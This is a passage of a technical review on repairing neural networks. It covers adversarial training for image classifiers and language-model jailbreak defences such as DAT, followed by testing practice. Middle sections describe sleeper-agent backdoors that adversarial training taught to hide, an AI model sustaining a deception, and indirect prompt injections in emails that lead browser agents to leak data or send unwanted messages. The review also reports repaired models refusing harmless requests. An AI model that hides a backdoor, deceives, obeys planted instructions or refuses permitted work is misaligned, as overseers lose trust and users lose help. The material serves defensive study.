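Some recent methods look for a cause first and then aim the repair at it. Zhang, Wang and Zhao (2025), in *AR2*, attribute failures under noise, blur and other corruptions to shifted attention. They measure attention with class activation maps. The last convolutional layer has many channels $f_k$, each a coarse grid over the image, and the map for class $c$ adds them up using the weights $w_k^c$ of the final layer:

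$$M_c = \sum_k w_k^c f_k$$

The map usually concentrates on the object in a clean photograph, but it often shifts off the object or breaks up when the photograph is corrupted. AR2 freezes one copy of the original network and trains another so that its maps on both clean and corrupted images match the frozen copy's maps on clean ones. It alternates this training with ordinary fine-tuning on both kinds of image.

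On CIFAR-10 with 15 simulated corruptions, AR2 lowered the mean corruption error from 94.2 to 30.4, while fine-tuning without the maps lowered it only to 82.0. This comparison changes the training procedure and is good evidence that matching the maps helps. The gap may be somewhat exaggerated, because fine-tuning did surprisingly badly on some corruptions, such as Gaussian noise, where it reduced the error only from 186.0 to 166.0.

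The comparison doesn't test whether shifted attention caused the failures. In a ResNet, the average of $M_c$ over the image is the score for class $c$, apart from a constant. As the method's loss is written, matching the maps therefore also pushes the scores on a corrupted image towards those on the clean one. That would help regardless of where the network's attention lay. A control could keep the average of each map the same but move its bright region elsewhere in the image. AR2 also produces a separate network for each corruption, so whoever repairs the network has to know the corruption in advance.

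*DeepProv* (Ben Hmida, Amich and colleagues, 2025) looks for the cause of a failure in the neurons. Its program records which neurons are active on clean and on attacked inputs, and how strongly, as graphs of the network's computation. A second network learns to distinguish the two kinds of graph, and the program finds the neurons that contribute most to the distinction. The repair changes these neurons' activity while the network runs, without changing the weights. It switches off neurons that are active only under attack and moves others to their usual value on clean inputs. The program tests each change and keeps it if accuracy under attack rises by more than clean accuracy falls.

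DeepProv therefore intervenes on the presumed cause, and the effect is large. In a digit classifier, accuracy under a one-step attack rose from 5.89% to 73.1%, while clean accuracy fell from 97.70% to 97.11%. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD rose from 3.14% to 63.29%, while clean accuracy fell from 87.94% to 84.67%. The ResNet-18 repair also required a detector to select which inputs to correct.

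But changing a neuron can restore the right answer even if the neuron only passes on a disturbance that began elsewhere in the network. The neurons chosen for repair also depend on the attack. When Ben Hmida and colleagues built the repair from APGD-DLR, a stronger relative of PGD, it raised the digit classifier's accuracy under the one-step attack only from 5.89% to 9.16%. If the program had found a common cause of these failures, the repair should have worked better against the one-step attack. In their main results, Ben Hmida and colleagues also don't test the corrected network against attacks recomputed for it, a test that Thakur and colleagues' retrained networks failed.

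Causal repair methods use intervention explicitly. Vares and Johnson's survey describes CARE, which estimates how much the output changes on average when it sets a neuron to a given value, then searches for new weights for the neurons it judges responsible. Researchers have applied CARE to unfair predictions and to hidden triggers planted by attackers, although fixing the unwanted behaviour involves a trade-off with keeping the original accuracy. Another method in the survey, CausalAdv, starts from a causal diagram in which spurious features make networks vulnerable to attack, and trains the network to rely on those features less. Better robustness afterwards is only indirect evidence that the diagram was right. Vares and Johnson ran no experiments, and they note that causal repair has no standard benchmark, so these methods are hard to compare.

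DeepProv and CARE both intervene on neurons, so an engineer can use them to choose what to change inside a network, but not to decide what kind of photograph to collect or include in a test. Of the methods here, only the copy/paste test both intervenes and produces a description in ordinary words.

### Repairing without a diagnosis

Adversarial training cannot fully identify which features caused a network's errors. Its loss rewards correct answers on altered images but has no term for the feature that caused an error. The attack follows the gradient, which combines the effects of all the features the network uses. Training then makes the network rely less on many fragile features at once, including some that predict the label well. Saving every perturbation from the run therefore doesn't give an engineer a list of the features the network stopped using.

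The rest comes from skipping the diagnosis, which is easy to do because adversarial training needs only a network and labelled images. Before retraining, the engineer can still look through the natural failures, run a tool like Barlow or search for feature-level patches. Keeping the old weights also helps, because the repaired network may no longer make the error that needs explaining.

Repairing a network with natural images doesn't guarantee an explanation of why it failed either. A cluster of failures, such as those HUDD produces, is only a hypothesis about a cause until someone adds or removes the shared feature and the errors appear or disappear with it. If they don't, the cluster needs another explanation before anyone spends the labelling budget on it.

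## Adversarial training as a repair for language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train these models to refuse requests for harmful help, but some prompts still get a harmful answer. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get one. A repair should make the model refuse such prompts and keep answering everything else as before.

### From pixels to prompts

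An attack on an image classifier makes small changes so that the original label stays correct. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) describes a different requirement for language models, which is that they should not produce harmful content in response to any prompt. The altered prompt therefore doesn't have to mean the same as the original.

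Text also can't change by a small amount, as the brightness of a pixel can. One way round this is to search for replacement words, which takes a lot of computation. The other is to attack the numbers inside the model. A language model first turns each token into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. Continuous adversarial training adds a perturbation to these numbers and strengthens it by following the gradient, much as PGD does with pixels. The perturbed embeddings usually don't match any words a person could type. Latent adversarial training does the same to the signals in a later layer.

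The perturbed prompt does not have to keep its meaning, so limiting the size of the perturbation matters less. Hu and colleagues set no effective size limit and capped only the number of attack steps, at 20 for one model and 40 for another.

A model that refuses every request never gives a harmful answer, so the training also needs a loss on ordinary prompts. This loss usually penalises any difference between the model's answers and those of a frozen copy from before the repair.

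### Poor coverage and poor search

Hu and colleagues start from the puzzling observation that a model may refuse a request even when an attacker has added an optimised string of characters, yet answer the same request in the past tense or in another language. Nobody optimised these rephrasings against the model, so they resemble the half-hidden cars more than the altered photographs.

Hu and colleagues trace the problem to two kinds of error in the min-max objective. Training can miss the worst perturbation near a prompt, which is poor search, or the training set can contain too few of the prompts people might write, which is poor coverage. Suppose a training set has 100 harmful requests, each phrased in one way. Even a perfect search around each phrasing may never reach its translation, because the translation has different embeddings. According to Hu and colleagues, earlier methods improved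 search but neglected coverage.

Their remedy is Distributional Adversarial Training, or DAT. It generates natural-looking prompts to improve coverage, then runs continuous adversarial training around each of them.

### Sampling prompts from the answer

An ordinary language model estimates how likely an answer $y$ is after a prompt $x$. DAT needs the reverse, the prompts that are likely to have come before a given harmful answer. By Bayes' rule,

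$$p(x \mid y) \propto p(x)\, p(y \mid x)$$

so a prompt scores well if people are likely to write it and it is likely to produce the answer. Suppose one prompt in a million is a plain rephrasing that gets the harmful answer 10% of the time. A meaningless string gets it 90% of the time but occurs once in a trillion prompts. The rephrasing is then about 110,000 times as likely to have come before the answer. An attack that looks only at $p(y \mid x)$ would choose the string.

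A diffusion language model can sample such prompts because it generates text by filling in gaps anywhere in a passage. A program can supply the answer and let the model fill in the prompt. Hu and colleagues took harmful behaviours from HarmBench, a public collection for testing language models, and had the diffusion model LLaDA-8B write 1,000 prompts for each. They ran every prompt on the model they wanted to repair, scored the replies with an automatic judge and kept the 16 most effective per behaviour, which gave 1,600 training prompts.

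The sampled prompts varied more than prompts from two other attacks. Those that worked on Llama3-8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion weights, also worked on five other models more often than the other attacks' prompts did. This transfer supports the idea that the sampled prompts exploit weaknesses shared by many models, because a string tuned to one model's gradients seldom works on another.

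### The loss

Write $w$ for the model's weights, $w_0$ for the weights before the repair, $r$ for a refusal and $u$ for an ordinary prompt. DAT minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y,\; x \sim p_{\text{diff}}(x \mid y)}\Big[\max_{\delta}\big(\log p_w(y \mid x+\delta) - \log p_w(r \mid x+\delta)\big)\Big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_u\, \text{KL}\big(p_{w_0}(\cdot \mid u)\,\|\,p_w(\cdot \mid u)\big)$$

The bracket compares the probability of the harmful answer with that of the refusal. Suppose these are 0.01 and 0.9 for some prompt, so the difference of their logarithms is −4.5. An attack on the embeddings changes the probabilities to 0.2 and 0.1, which raises the difference to 0.69. If training then brings them to 0.02 and 0.5 under the same attack, the difference falls to −3.2.

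The bracket has no lower limit, since the logarithm of the harmful answer's probability keeps falling as that probability approaches zero. The KL term has to stop the rest of the model's behaviour from drifting. If the old model began its reply to an ordinary prompt helpfully 90% of the time and apologetically 10% of the time, and the new model's split is 60% and 40%, the divergence is 0.23. Hu and colleagues computed this term on UltraChat, a large set of ordinary conversations.

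They also prove a bound on the error that comes from using sampled prompts. Let $M$ be the largest absolute value of the loss. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average total variation distance between the real prompts for a harmful answer and the generated ones, a measure that runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. Then

$$|R_{\text{real}} - R_{\text{generated}}| \le 2M\varepsilon$$

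where each $R$ is the average worst-case loss on that kind of prompt. With $M$ at 5 and $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, the two can differ by at most 1. The bound explains why a better generator should help, but it can't certify a repair. Nobody knows $\varepsilon$, because nobody can write down the distribution of real prompts. And keeping the 16 most effective prompts out of 1,000 changes the distribution that the theorem describes.

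### Results on two models

Hu and colleagues tested the repaired models on 100 harmful behaviours from another collection, JailbreakBench. Their five attacks were optimising text with the model's gradients, having another language model rewrite the request, making random changes to the text, repeating the plain request, and sampling prompts from the diffusion model. The table gives the percentage of behaviours for which each attack succeeded on Llama3-8B. MixAT, an earlier method, trains on both altered text and altered embeddings.

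| Training | Optimised text | Rewriting | Random changes | Plain request | Sampled prompts | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 30 | 99 | 33 | 98 | 100 |
| Continuous adversarial training | 4 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 88 | 88 |
| Latent adversarial training | 9 | 15 | 0 | 1 | 94 | 94 |
| MixAT | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 77 | 77 |
| Sampled prompts alone | 20 | 13 | 88 | 4 | 23 | 88 |
| DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 32 | 36 |

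Continuous adversarial training alone and training on the sampled prompts alone each left 88% of behaviours open to at least one attack. Adversarial training stopped the random changes but did little against the sampled prompts, while training on the sampled prompts did the opposite. Combining the two lowered the share to 36%.

This is the closest the evidence comes to comparing the two kinds of repair on one network, although the added prompts came from a generator, not from users. It agrees with the results on images, where extra photographs gave little protection against attacks and networks trained to resist attacks did badly on foggy images.

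On Qwen2.5-14B, a larger model from Alibaba, at least one attack succeeded on 93% of behaviours after continuous adversarial training, 75% after MixAT and 18% after DAT.

However, the sampled prompts in the test came from the same kind of generator as DAT's training data. Adding up each method's figures for the other four attacks in the table shows that together they broke at most 17% of behaviours for continuous adversarial training, 10% for MixAT and 18% for DAT. Nearly all of DAT's advantage therefore comes from its resistance to the sampled prompts.

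### More prompts and better prompts

Hu and colleagues varied the number of sampled prompts per behaviour to test whether coverage explains the improvement. When they increased the number from one to 16, the sampled-prompt attack on Llama3-8B succeeded for 22% of behaviours, down from 54%, while compliance with harmless requests stayed at about 40%. The main table reports 32% for the same attack with 16 prompts, but that version of the model complied with 46.4% of harmless requests, so the two versions probably differ in how strongly training favoured refusal.

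A second experiment compared training on the 16 best and the 16 worst of the 1,000 prompts for each behaviour. At equal compliance with harmless requests, the model trained on the best prompts resisted the sampled-prompt attack on 78% of behaviours. The model trained on the worst prompts resisted it on 39%, less than the 46% achieved with a single good prompt per behaviour. The number of added prompts therefore can't explain the benefit.

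Hu and colleagues take this as evidence that training prompts must be likely under natural language. But they ranked the prompts by how likely the target model was to give the harmful answer, and the lowest-ranked prompts didn't elicit it even from the unrepaired model. A model can learn little from a prompt that causes no failure, however natural the prompt is. Separating the two explanations would require comparing natural and unnatural prompts that are equally good at eliciting harmful answers.

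### A test by another group

*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares DAT with other methods on three models, using seven attacks and no diffusion prompts. It rates the harmfulness of replies from 0 to 100. The original Llama-3-8B averages 15.7 across the attacks, compared with 6.3 after DAT and 6.6 after latent adversarial training.

In Chen and colleagues' comparison, DAT's large lead almost disappears. One of the attacks translates the request into other languages. Vulnerability to this kind of rephrasing motivated DAT, yet DAT scores 4.1 on the attack, compared with 4.2 for latent adversarial training. Chen and colleagues retrained every method under a common setup, so their version of DAT may be weaker than the original. But the result suggests that better coverage of one generator's prompts doesn't automatically extend to other natural rephrasings.

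Their own method aims for variety in a different way. It adds a direction $v_k$ to the signals in an early layer and measures the average shift $c_k$ in a later layer over a batch of harmful prompts. The attack searches for 512 directions at once, maximising the nuclear norm of the matrix whose columns are the shifts. This norm is the sum of the matrix's singular values, and it is large when the shifts are big and point in different directions. For example, shifts of (3, 0) and (0, 4) have a nuclear norm of 7, while shifts of (3, 0) and (4, 0), which point the same way, have a norm of only 5.

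Training then rewards the model for refusing under every direction. On Llama-3-8B, the average score fell to 4.2. Most of the difference from DAT came from an attack that disguises requests as computer code, on which the original model scored 22.3, DAT 19.0 and the new method 8.3. In a separate experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, the 64 most dissimilar directions protected the model as well as all 512, which supports the view that variety matters more than quantity.

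### Harmless requests that the model now refuses

The main drawback of these repairs is that the models refuse more harmless requests. XSTest checks for exaggerated caution using prompts that include harmless questions resembling dangerous ones. Llama3-8B's compliance score on it fell from 0.660 to 0.464 after repair with DAT, a relative drop of 30%. If the score is the share of harmless prompts answered, at least 19.6% of them changed from an answer to a refusal, and each of those changes is a regression.

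On Llama3-8B, continuous adversarial training alone also gave 0.464, and the sampled prompts alone gave 0.536. Adding natural-looking prompts to adversarial training therefore didn't reduce compliance any further on this test. It did on Qwen2.5-14B, where compliance fell from 0.748 to 0.544 with continuous adversarial training and to 0.464 with DAT.

General knowledge declined much less. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, Llama3-8B scored 63.8% before DAT and 63.9% after. Qwen2.5-14B fell from 78.9% to 77.3%, and its score on a set of easier science questions fell from 86.2% to 81.6%. Checking only Llama3-8B's exam scores would miss the repair's side effects.

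The perturbation may be one reason the model refuses harmless requests. With no limit on its size, an attack can move a prompt far from where it began, possibly into a region where harmless requests lie, and the model is still trained to refuse there. This would be like training on an altered image whose old label no longer fits. This explanation is a conjecture, but it would be easy to test by training with several different limits.

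Chen and colleagues found the same side effect with OR-Bench, another set of harmless prompts that sound risky. The original Llama-3-8B refused 10.0% of them. It refused 38.4% after latent adversarial training, 27.4% after DAT, and 19.5% after their own method. Their loss on ordinary prompts differs from DAT's only in that it adds the perturbation to these prompts too and still trains the model to give its old answer, so the model can't learn to refuse whenever there is a perturbation. Their training data also included 1,000 harmless prompts from OR-Bench, separate from the test prompts but of the same kind, which may account for part of the improvement. On Mistral-7B, however, their method led to slightly more refusals than DAT, 4.2% compared with 3.3%.

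Giving the KL term more weight makes the repaired model more compliant but less robust. Hu and colleagues tried a range of settings, and at every level of compliance DAT resisted the sampled-prompt attack better than the earlier methods.

### The high-stakes reliability study

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used people as the attackers in the first large attempt to make a language system avoid a failure altogether (*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, 2022). Their system continued short stories, and the failure was any continuation in which a character got hurt. One model wrote the continuations, while a classifier estimated the chance of injury and discarded any continuation that scored above a threshold. They repaired only the classifier, which had 304 million weights.

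The original training data had 166,210 labelled passages from fan fiction. Three rounds of attack added to it:

- Contractors wrote 1,492 passages that the classifier wrongly considered safe or nearly so.
- GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, paraphrased such passages, which gave 12,514 more.
- Contractors rewrote 4,904 passages with a tool that highlighted the words with most influence on the classifier and suggested replacements.

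Ziegler and colleagues removed one original passage for every one they added, so that all versions of the classifier trained on the same amount of data. Passages from the attacks made up about 11% of the last version's training data.

To measure robustness, they timed how long contractors needed to find a new failure. With the tool, this took 13 minutes on average against the original classifier and 26 against the final one. Without the tool, it took 20 and 44 minutes. Adversarial training roughly doubled the time needed, but contractors with the tool could still find a failure in under half an hour on average.

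The attacks that worked on the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, so most of its remaining failures predated the repair. They also seemed milder. The worst example against the original classifier mentioned a lost hand, while the worst against the final one only implied a death. But this impression comes from one researcher's ratings of ten passages per classifier, and members of the team later found more blatant failures.

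The original and final classifiers each missed two of the 2,447 injuries in 100,033 new, ordinary passages. Ziegler and colleagues conclude that adversarial training left ordinary performance intact. With so few misses, however, the test can hardly detect a change in either direction. Two misses are compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about one in 10,000 injuries to three in 1,000.

The final classifier also rejected 24.5% of harmless passages, about the same as the original's 25.5%. These rejections did little harm in this system because the first model could write another continuation. Readers preferred the filtered stories to the unfiltered ones 49.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality. A chat model can't be as strict, because a person whose harmless question is refused gets no answer.

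Ziegler and colleagues tried to train a language model to carry out the attacks, but failed. They suggested automated attackers as future work, and by 2025 developers were using them routinely.

### When training teaches a model to hide a failure

A language model may keep a harmful behaviour even when adversarial attacks no longer elicit it. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained "sleeper agents", language models with a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that stays dormant until a trigger appears in the prompt. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that the behaviour could persist through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers better, so they hid the behaviour more effectively.

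Suppose, for example, that a model misbehaves every time a prompt contains a certain phrase, and 30% of the time when it contains a similar one. Testers who don't know the exact phrase are more likely to come across similar ones. Training on their examples reduces the failure rate on similar phrases from 30% to zero. But the exact phrase never appeared in those examples, so the training doesn't push the model to change its response to it, and it rewards the model for distinguishing that phrase from similar ones. The testers now find no failures and may conclude that the repair worked.

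The same thing could happen to any repair that relies on failures that have been found, including one that adds natural prompts. The trigger would come up in DAT only if the diffusion model happened to generate it.

Hubinger and colleagues inserted the backdoors deliberately, so their experiments show that adversarial training can fail to remove a hidden behaviour, but not how often ordinary training produces one. The survey links this result to a later observation by Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. Apollo found that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 sometimes kept up a deception when testers asked about it. This shows deception persisting within a conversation, but doesn't test what adversarial training does to a backdoor.

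### Gemini and instructions hidden in data

Developers now use adversarial training on models that act for their users, mainly to defend against indirect prompt injection. In this attack, someone hides instructions in an email or web page that the model reads during a task. The model may then follow these instructions instead of the user's request and, for instance, send private information to the attacker.

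*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account, describing how Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5. The researchers generated many conversations in which the model uses tools such as email, inserted injections that automated attacks had found, and kept the injections that succeeded. For each, they produced a correct response by giving the model an extra warning and checking that it did what the user had asked. They then trained the model to give that response without the warning. Because the model had written the correct responses itself, they stayed close to its usual style, which reduces the risk of regressions. The researchers also used reinforcement learning, which rewards good behaviour without needing a correct response to imitate.

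They ran fresh attacks on the new model and compared it with Gemini 2.0. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool. The table shows the percentage of test cases in which the model leaked a passport number.

| Attack | Email, 2.0 | Email, 2.5 | Calendar, 2.0 | Calendar, 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP (natural language) | 99.8 | 53.6 | 100 | 94.6 |
| Actor-critic (natural language) | 66.2 | 40.8 | 96.8 | 59.6 |
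| Beam search (random tokens) | 74.8 | 4.2 | 98.6 | 0 |

The average reduction is 47 percentage points for each tool, so on average the protection carried over fully to a tool outside the training data. But an attacker would use whichever attack works best, and the best attack's success rate fell from 99.8% to 53.6% for email and only from 100% to 94.6% for the calendar.

Before running these attacks, Shi and colleagues had tried 1,799 prompts containing injections they had optimised against Gemini 2.0. The injections succeeded 92% of the time on the old model and 18% on the new one. They write that they would have overestimated the new model's robustness if they had stopped there. The retrained image networks of Thakur and colleagues had shown the same thing on a small scale.

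In the calendar test, a written warning of a few sentences, placed after the untrusted data, protected against TAP far better than adversarial training did. TAP succeeded 10.8% of the time on Gemini 2.0 with the warning alone, and 94.6% of the time on Gemini 2.5 with adversarial training alone. Adding the warning to Gemini 2.5 lowered TAP's success rate to 6.2%.

Shi and colleagues report no noticeable loss of general ability and reject the idea that adversarial training always makes models worse. Their evidence is that Gemini 2.5 did as well as other leading models on a public leaderboard. A comparison with a copy of Gemini 2.5 that had skipped the adversarial training would be much more informative about both the benefit of the training and any loss of ability. The two Gemini versions differ in many other ways, and Shi and colleagues found that models which follow instructions better are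 sometimes easier to attack.

### Browser agents in 2025 and 2026

In December 2025, OpenAI gave all users of ChatGPT Atlas, its web browser, an adversarially trained version of the model that operates it. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the attacker, a language model trained by reinforcement learning. The attacker proposes an injection, receives a simulation of the browser agent's response, and revises the injection several times before submitting a final version. In one example, a hidden instruction in an email led the agent to send the user's resignation instead of the out-of-office reply the user had asked for. OpenAI continues this repair by training new versions of the agent on the attacks that currently succeed. It expects prompt injection will probably never be fully solved, and it published no success rates from before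 or after the training.

Anthropic also uses reinforcement learning, rewarding its Claude models for recognising and refusing prompt injections in simulated web pages. It measured the model and its surrounding safeguards separately. An attacker that adapted to the model and had 100 attempts per test environment succeeded in 13.8% of attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 8.0% on the newer Claude Opus 4.5. The improved safeguards, which include a program that scans incoming content, made more difference than the change of model, reducing the rates to 1.9% and 1.4%.

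Such percentages depend on how many attempts the attacker gets. In a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, as reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. If every attempt independently had the same 4.7% chance of success, the last two figures would be 38% and 99%. The lower measured rates suggest that attacks succeed easily in some scenarios and almost never in others.

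Attack success rates also depend on the task. VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 in a coding environment succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts without safeguards and 2.09% with them. For the browser, the figure in its headline was 31% before safeguards.

By July 2026 the figures were much lower. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes attack success rates within 15 attempts of 2.0% for Claude Opus 5, 5.5% for Opus 4.8, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In Anthropic's safety evaluations of AI agents, Opus 5 improved most over Opus 4.8 in resistance to prompt injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on the browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios. Even if these scenarios were a random sample of real situations, zero failures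 in 129 would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%, and real attackers will look for situations that the test left out.

Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 are different models, so the fall from 5.5% to 2.0% can't be credited to adversarial training alone. General improvements in the model could account for part of it, as could the safeguards in a finished product.

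## How to test a repair and choose between methods

A repaired network needs several tests, because each one misses errors that another would catch. The same tests work whether the repair used adversarial training or added natural images, and the engineer should also run them on the original network for comparison.

### Seven tests in order

| Test | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| 1. Clean test set | A general loss of accuracy |
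| 2. Held-out natural failures of the repaired kind | A repair that only memorised its training images |
| 3. Results by class and group | A loss in a small group that the average hides |
| 4. The attack used in training | Adversarial training that failed or overfitted |
| 5. Stronger attacks adapted to the repaired network | Robustness that holds only against a weak attack |
| 6. Attacks of another kind | Protection that covers only one type of change |
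| 7. Image-by-image comparison with the old network | New errors outside the repair |

The first four tests run quickly, so they can expose a bad repair before anyone spends days on attacks. The comparison with the old network comes last because it has to use the final weights.

All of these tests need images that were not used in the repair. You et al. found that some repair studies had used test images for the repair, or had evaluated on the test set when they should have used a validation set. In their own comparison, they split CIFAR-10 into 45,000 images for the original training and 5,000 each for choosing the best version, repairing the network and testing it.

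A random split can still put near-copies on both sides. A car's camera that films the same half-hidden vehicle for ten seconds may produce 300 almost identical frames. If 200 go into the training set and 100 into the test set, the network can pass the test by memorizing that one vehicle. Splitting by drive, camera or person prevents this.

### Held-out failures

A network can learn to correct every failure it trains on without getting better at others. In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), SqueezeNet, a small ImageNet classifier, classified 18.6% of 752 difficult natural photographs correctly. Fine-tuning on all 752 raised this to 100%. But when Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on 80% of ImageNet-A, their collection of such photographs, it classified fewer than 2% of the remaining images correctly (*Natural Adversarial Examples*, 2019).

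Networks misclassify the ImageNet-A photographs for many different reasons, and *Provable Repair* notes that the photographs share no common feature. The dataset has 7,500 images in 200 classes, so the 80% used for training gave about 30 images per class. A cluster of failures with the same root cause should be easier to repair, provided that the held-out failures come from the same cluster.

The repaired network will get some held-out failures right by chance, because the engineer chose images that the old network got wrong. Further training on the original data alone would probably correct a few of them while causing errors on other images. The engineer can measure this effect by training a control network in the same way, but without added or altered images. If the control gets 15 out of 100 held-out failures right and the repaired network gets 40, the repair accounts for only about 25.

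On a small test set, chance can also shift the measured success rate considerably. If the repaired network gets 40 of 50 held-out failures right, its true success rate could be anywhere from about two thirds to nine tenths.

### Groups and regressions

A repair can raise accuracy and still widen the gap between groups. You et al. tested HUDD on CIFAR-10S, a version of CIFAR-10 in which some pictures are in colour and others are not. Accuracy rose by about 5% in relative terms, but their measure of the gap between colour and colourless pictures grew by 7%. On a set of faces, HUDD reduced the gap between racial groups by 24%, so the result on one dataset doesn't predict the result on another.

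After the same CIFAR-10S repair, the network misclassified some images it had previously classified correctly, and these made up 6.6% of the test set. Since accuracy still rose by about three points, roughly a tenth of the test images must have changed from wrong to right. *NeuRecover* (2022) calls this a shuffling effect and found it even within a single class. In *Arachne* (2019), retraining raised one classifier's accuracy on its training data only from 85.26% to 85.51%, but changed its answers in many classes that the repair was not meant to affect.

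The SqueezeNet repair reduced accuracy on other images more. Fine-tuning lowered it by more than 8% in every setting, and by over 15% in some. Computing the smallest change to one layer's weights that corrects the network's output on all the given images kept the drop below 6%, if the engineer picked the right layer.

An engineer can compare the predictions of the old and new networks without labels, so the comparison can cover many images from actual use. If the predictions differ on 2,000 of 100,000 images, only those 2,000 need labels to determine which network was right. This misses images that both networks get wrong, but it finds every regression among the 100,000.

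If a repair causes too many regressions, the engineer can keep both the original and repaired networks and average their confidence scores. You et al. found that this reduced regressions after one repair while keeping accuracy fairly high. However, it requires running two networks on every image.

### Masked gradients

Robust accuracy depends heavily on the attack's settings, as *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) points out. The engineer should therefore report the norm, the budget, the number of steps and the number of random starts along with the score. Passing the attack used in training is only a minimum. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), tests with attacks that haven't been adapted to the network are necessary but of very limited use.

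The main reason is gradient masking, in which the gradient no longer leads an attack to nearby adversarial examples. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes classifiers for voting ballots that were so confident that their gradients became zero. If a network's score for the right label is 110 higher than for the wrong one, the wrong label has a probability of about $10^{-48}$, which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The gradient is then also zero, so PGD leaves the image where it started. A different loss function can restore the gradient.

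*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) examines a more complicated case, a defence that adds random noise to several copies of an image at different resolutions and takes an answer from several layers of the network. A rule called CrossMax combines these answers by rescaling the scores and taking, for each label, the third-highest score across the layers. Small changes to the other layers' scores often have no effect on the result, so the gradient omits much of what an attack could exploit.

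Zhang and colleagues trained the defence on CIFAR-10 with its published code and attacked 100 test images at 8/255.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| PGD computed on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over the random noise | 27.5% |
| The same, with more steps and a different loss | 11.3% |

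On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 47.9% under AutoAttack to 13.8% under the adapted attack. AutoAttack is the standard test on RobustBench, so a good score there was not enough to show that the network was robust. Changes computed against this network often looked like the target class to a person, as they do with adversarially trained networks, but this network was still not robust.

Two existing checks would have exposed the problem. The first plots the loss around an image, and here it showed sharp spikes where PGD would get stuck. The second replaces the network's last layer with one that has a known adversarial example near every image, then runs the original attack. A sound attack should succeed every time, but this one succeeded only 60% of the time.

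A simpler check is to run the attack with more steps and more random starts. *MemLoss* (2025) did this for a network trained with a version of TRADES, and robust accuracy barely fell. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because extra steps don't help when the gradient is zero. Another check is to raise the budget to half the pixel range, which lets the attack turn every image plain grey. No network can then do better than guessing, so if the measured accuracy stays high, the attack has failed.

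The engineer should also count an image as robust only if it survives every attack, as *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends. If two attacks each fool the network on 40% of images, each gives a robust accuracy of 60%. But if they fool it on entirely different images, the network withstands both attacks on only 20%.

The defence in the table did not use adversarial training, which Zhang and colleagues regard as the notable exception to the pattern of later attacks breaking defences. However, *Auto-ART* (2026), a review, cites research showing that some settings of TRADES, a form of adversarial training, mask gradients and make the network look more robust than it is.

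Attacks can also contain errors. The first version of Zhang and colleagues' report overstated how often their attack succeeded. The attack ran in several stages and restarted the budget at each one, which allowed changes up to ten times too large. The researchers now save the altered images and use a separate program to check them against the original network and data.

### Attacks of another kind

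Adversarial training can make other failures worse. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, gradient-based retraining made the networks less accurate on the failures DeepHunter found. The drop was statistically significant (p = 0.024), but the p-value doesn't measure its size.

A network that classifies an image correctly under one attack may misclassify it under another. *Auto-ART* describes a benchmark that tested 16 networks against nine attacks at 20 strengths each. When an image counted as correct only if the network classified it correctly under all 180 combinations, accuracy fell below random guessing, even for networks whose average accuracy had improved. Few real attackers could use every combination, so an engineer should test against the ones that are plausible for the product.

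Networks repaired with natural images need these tests too. In You and colleagues' comparison, HUDD made networks easier to attack on all five datasets. On four of them, the attack's success rate rose by 4% to 9% in relative terms. The researchers suggest robust overfitting as a possible reason, but the cause is unclear because HUDD doesn't train on attacked images, and they didn't show that robustness on the training images was rising at the same time.

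### Generated tests that people reject

A generated test is valid only if people still recognise the picture and agree with its label. Suppose 200 of 1,000 generated images no longer fit their labels. A network that answers as people would can score at most about 80%, while a network that has learned the generator's mistakes can score higher. Invalid tests can make the worse repair look better, especially if the same program generated the training images.

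Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Repairing Failure-inducing Inputs with Input Reflection*, offer an automatic check. They train a network to place images with similar content close together, then measure the distance from a new image $x'$ to the nearest training image $x_t$. With $g$ for that distance and two limits $K_{\text{in}}$ and $K_{\text{out}}$, they treat an image as unusual but still meaningful if

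$$K_{\text{in}} < \min_{x_t} g(x', x_t) < K_{\text{out}}$$

A closer image counts as ordinary, and one further away as foreign to the task. The researchers used this method to judge the output of four test generators. It recognised 75.5% of the unusual but meaningful images. It can save people time by sorting the images first, but they still need to check a sample of the labels.

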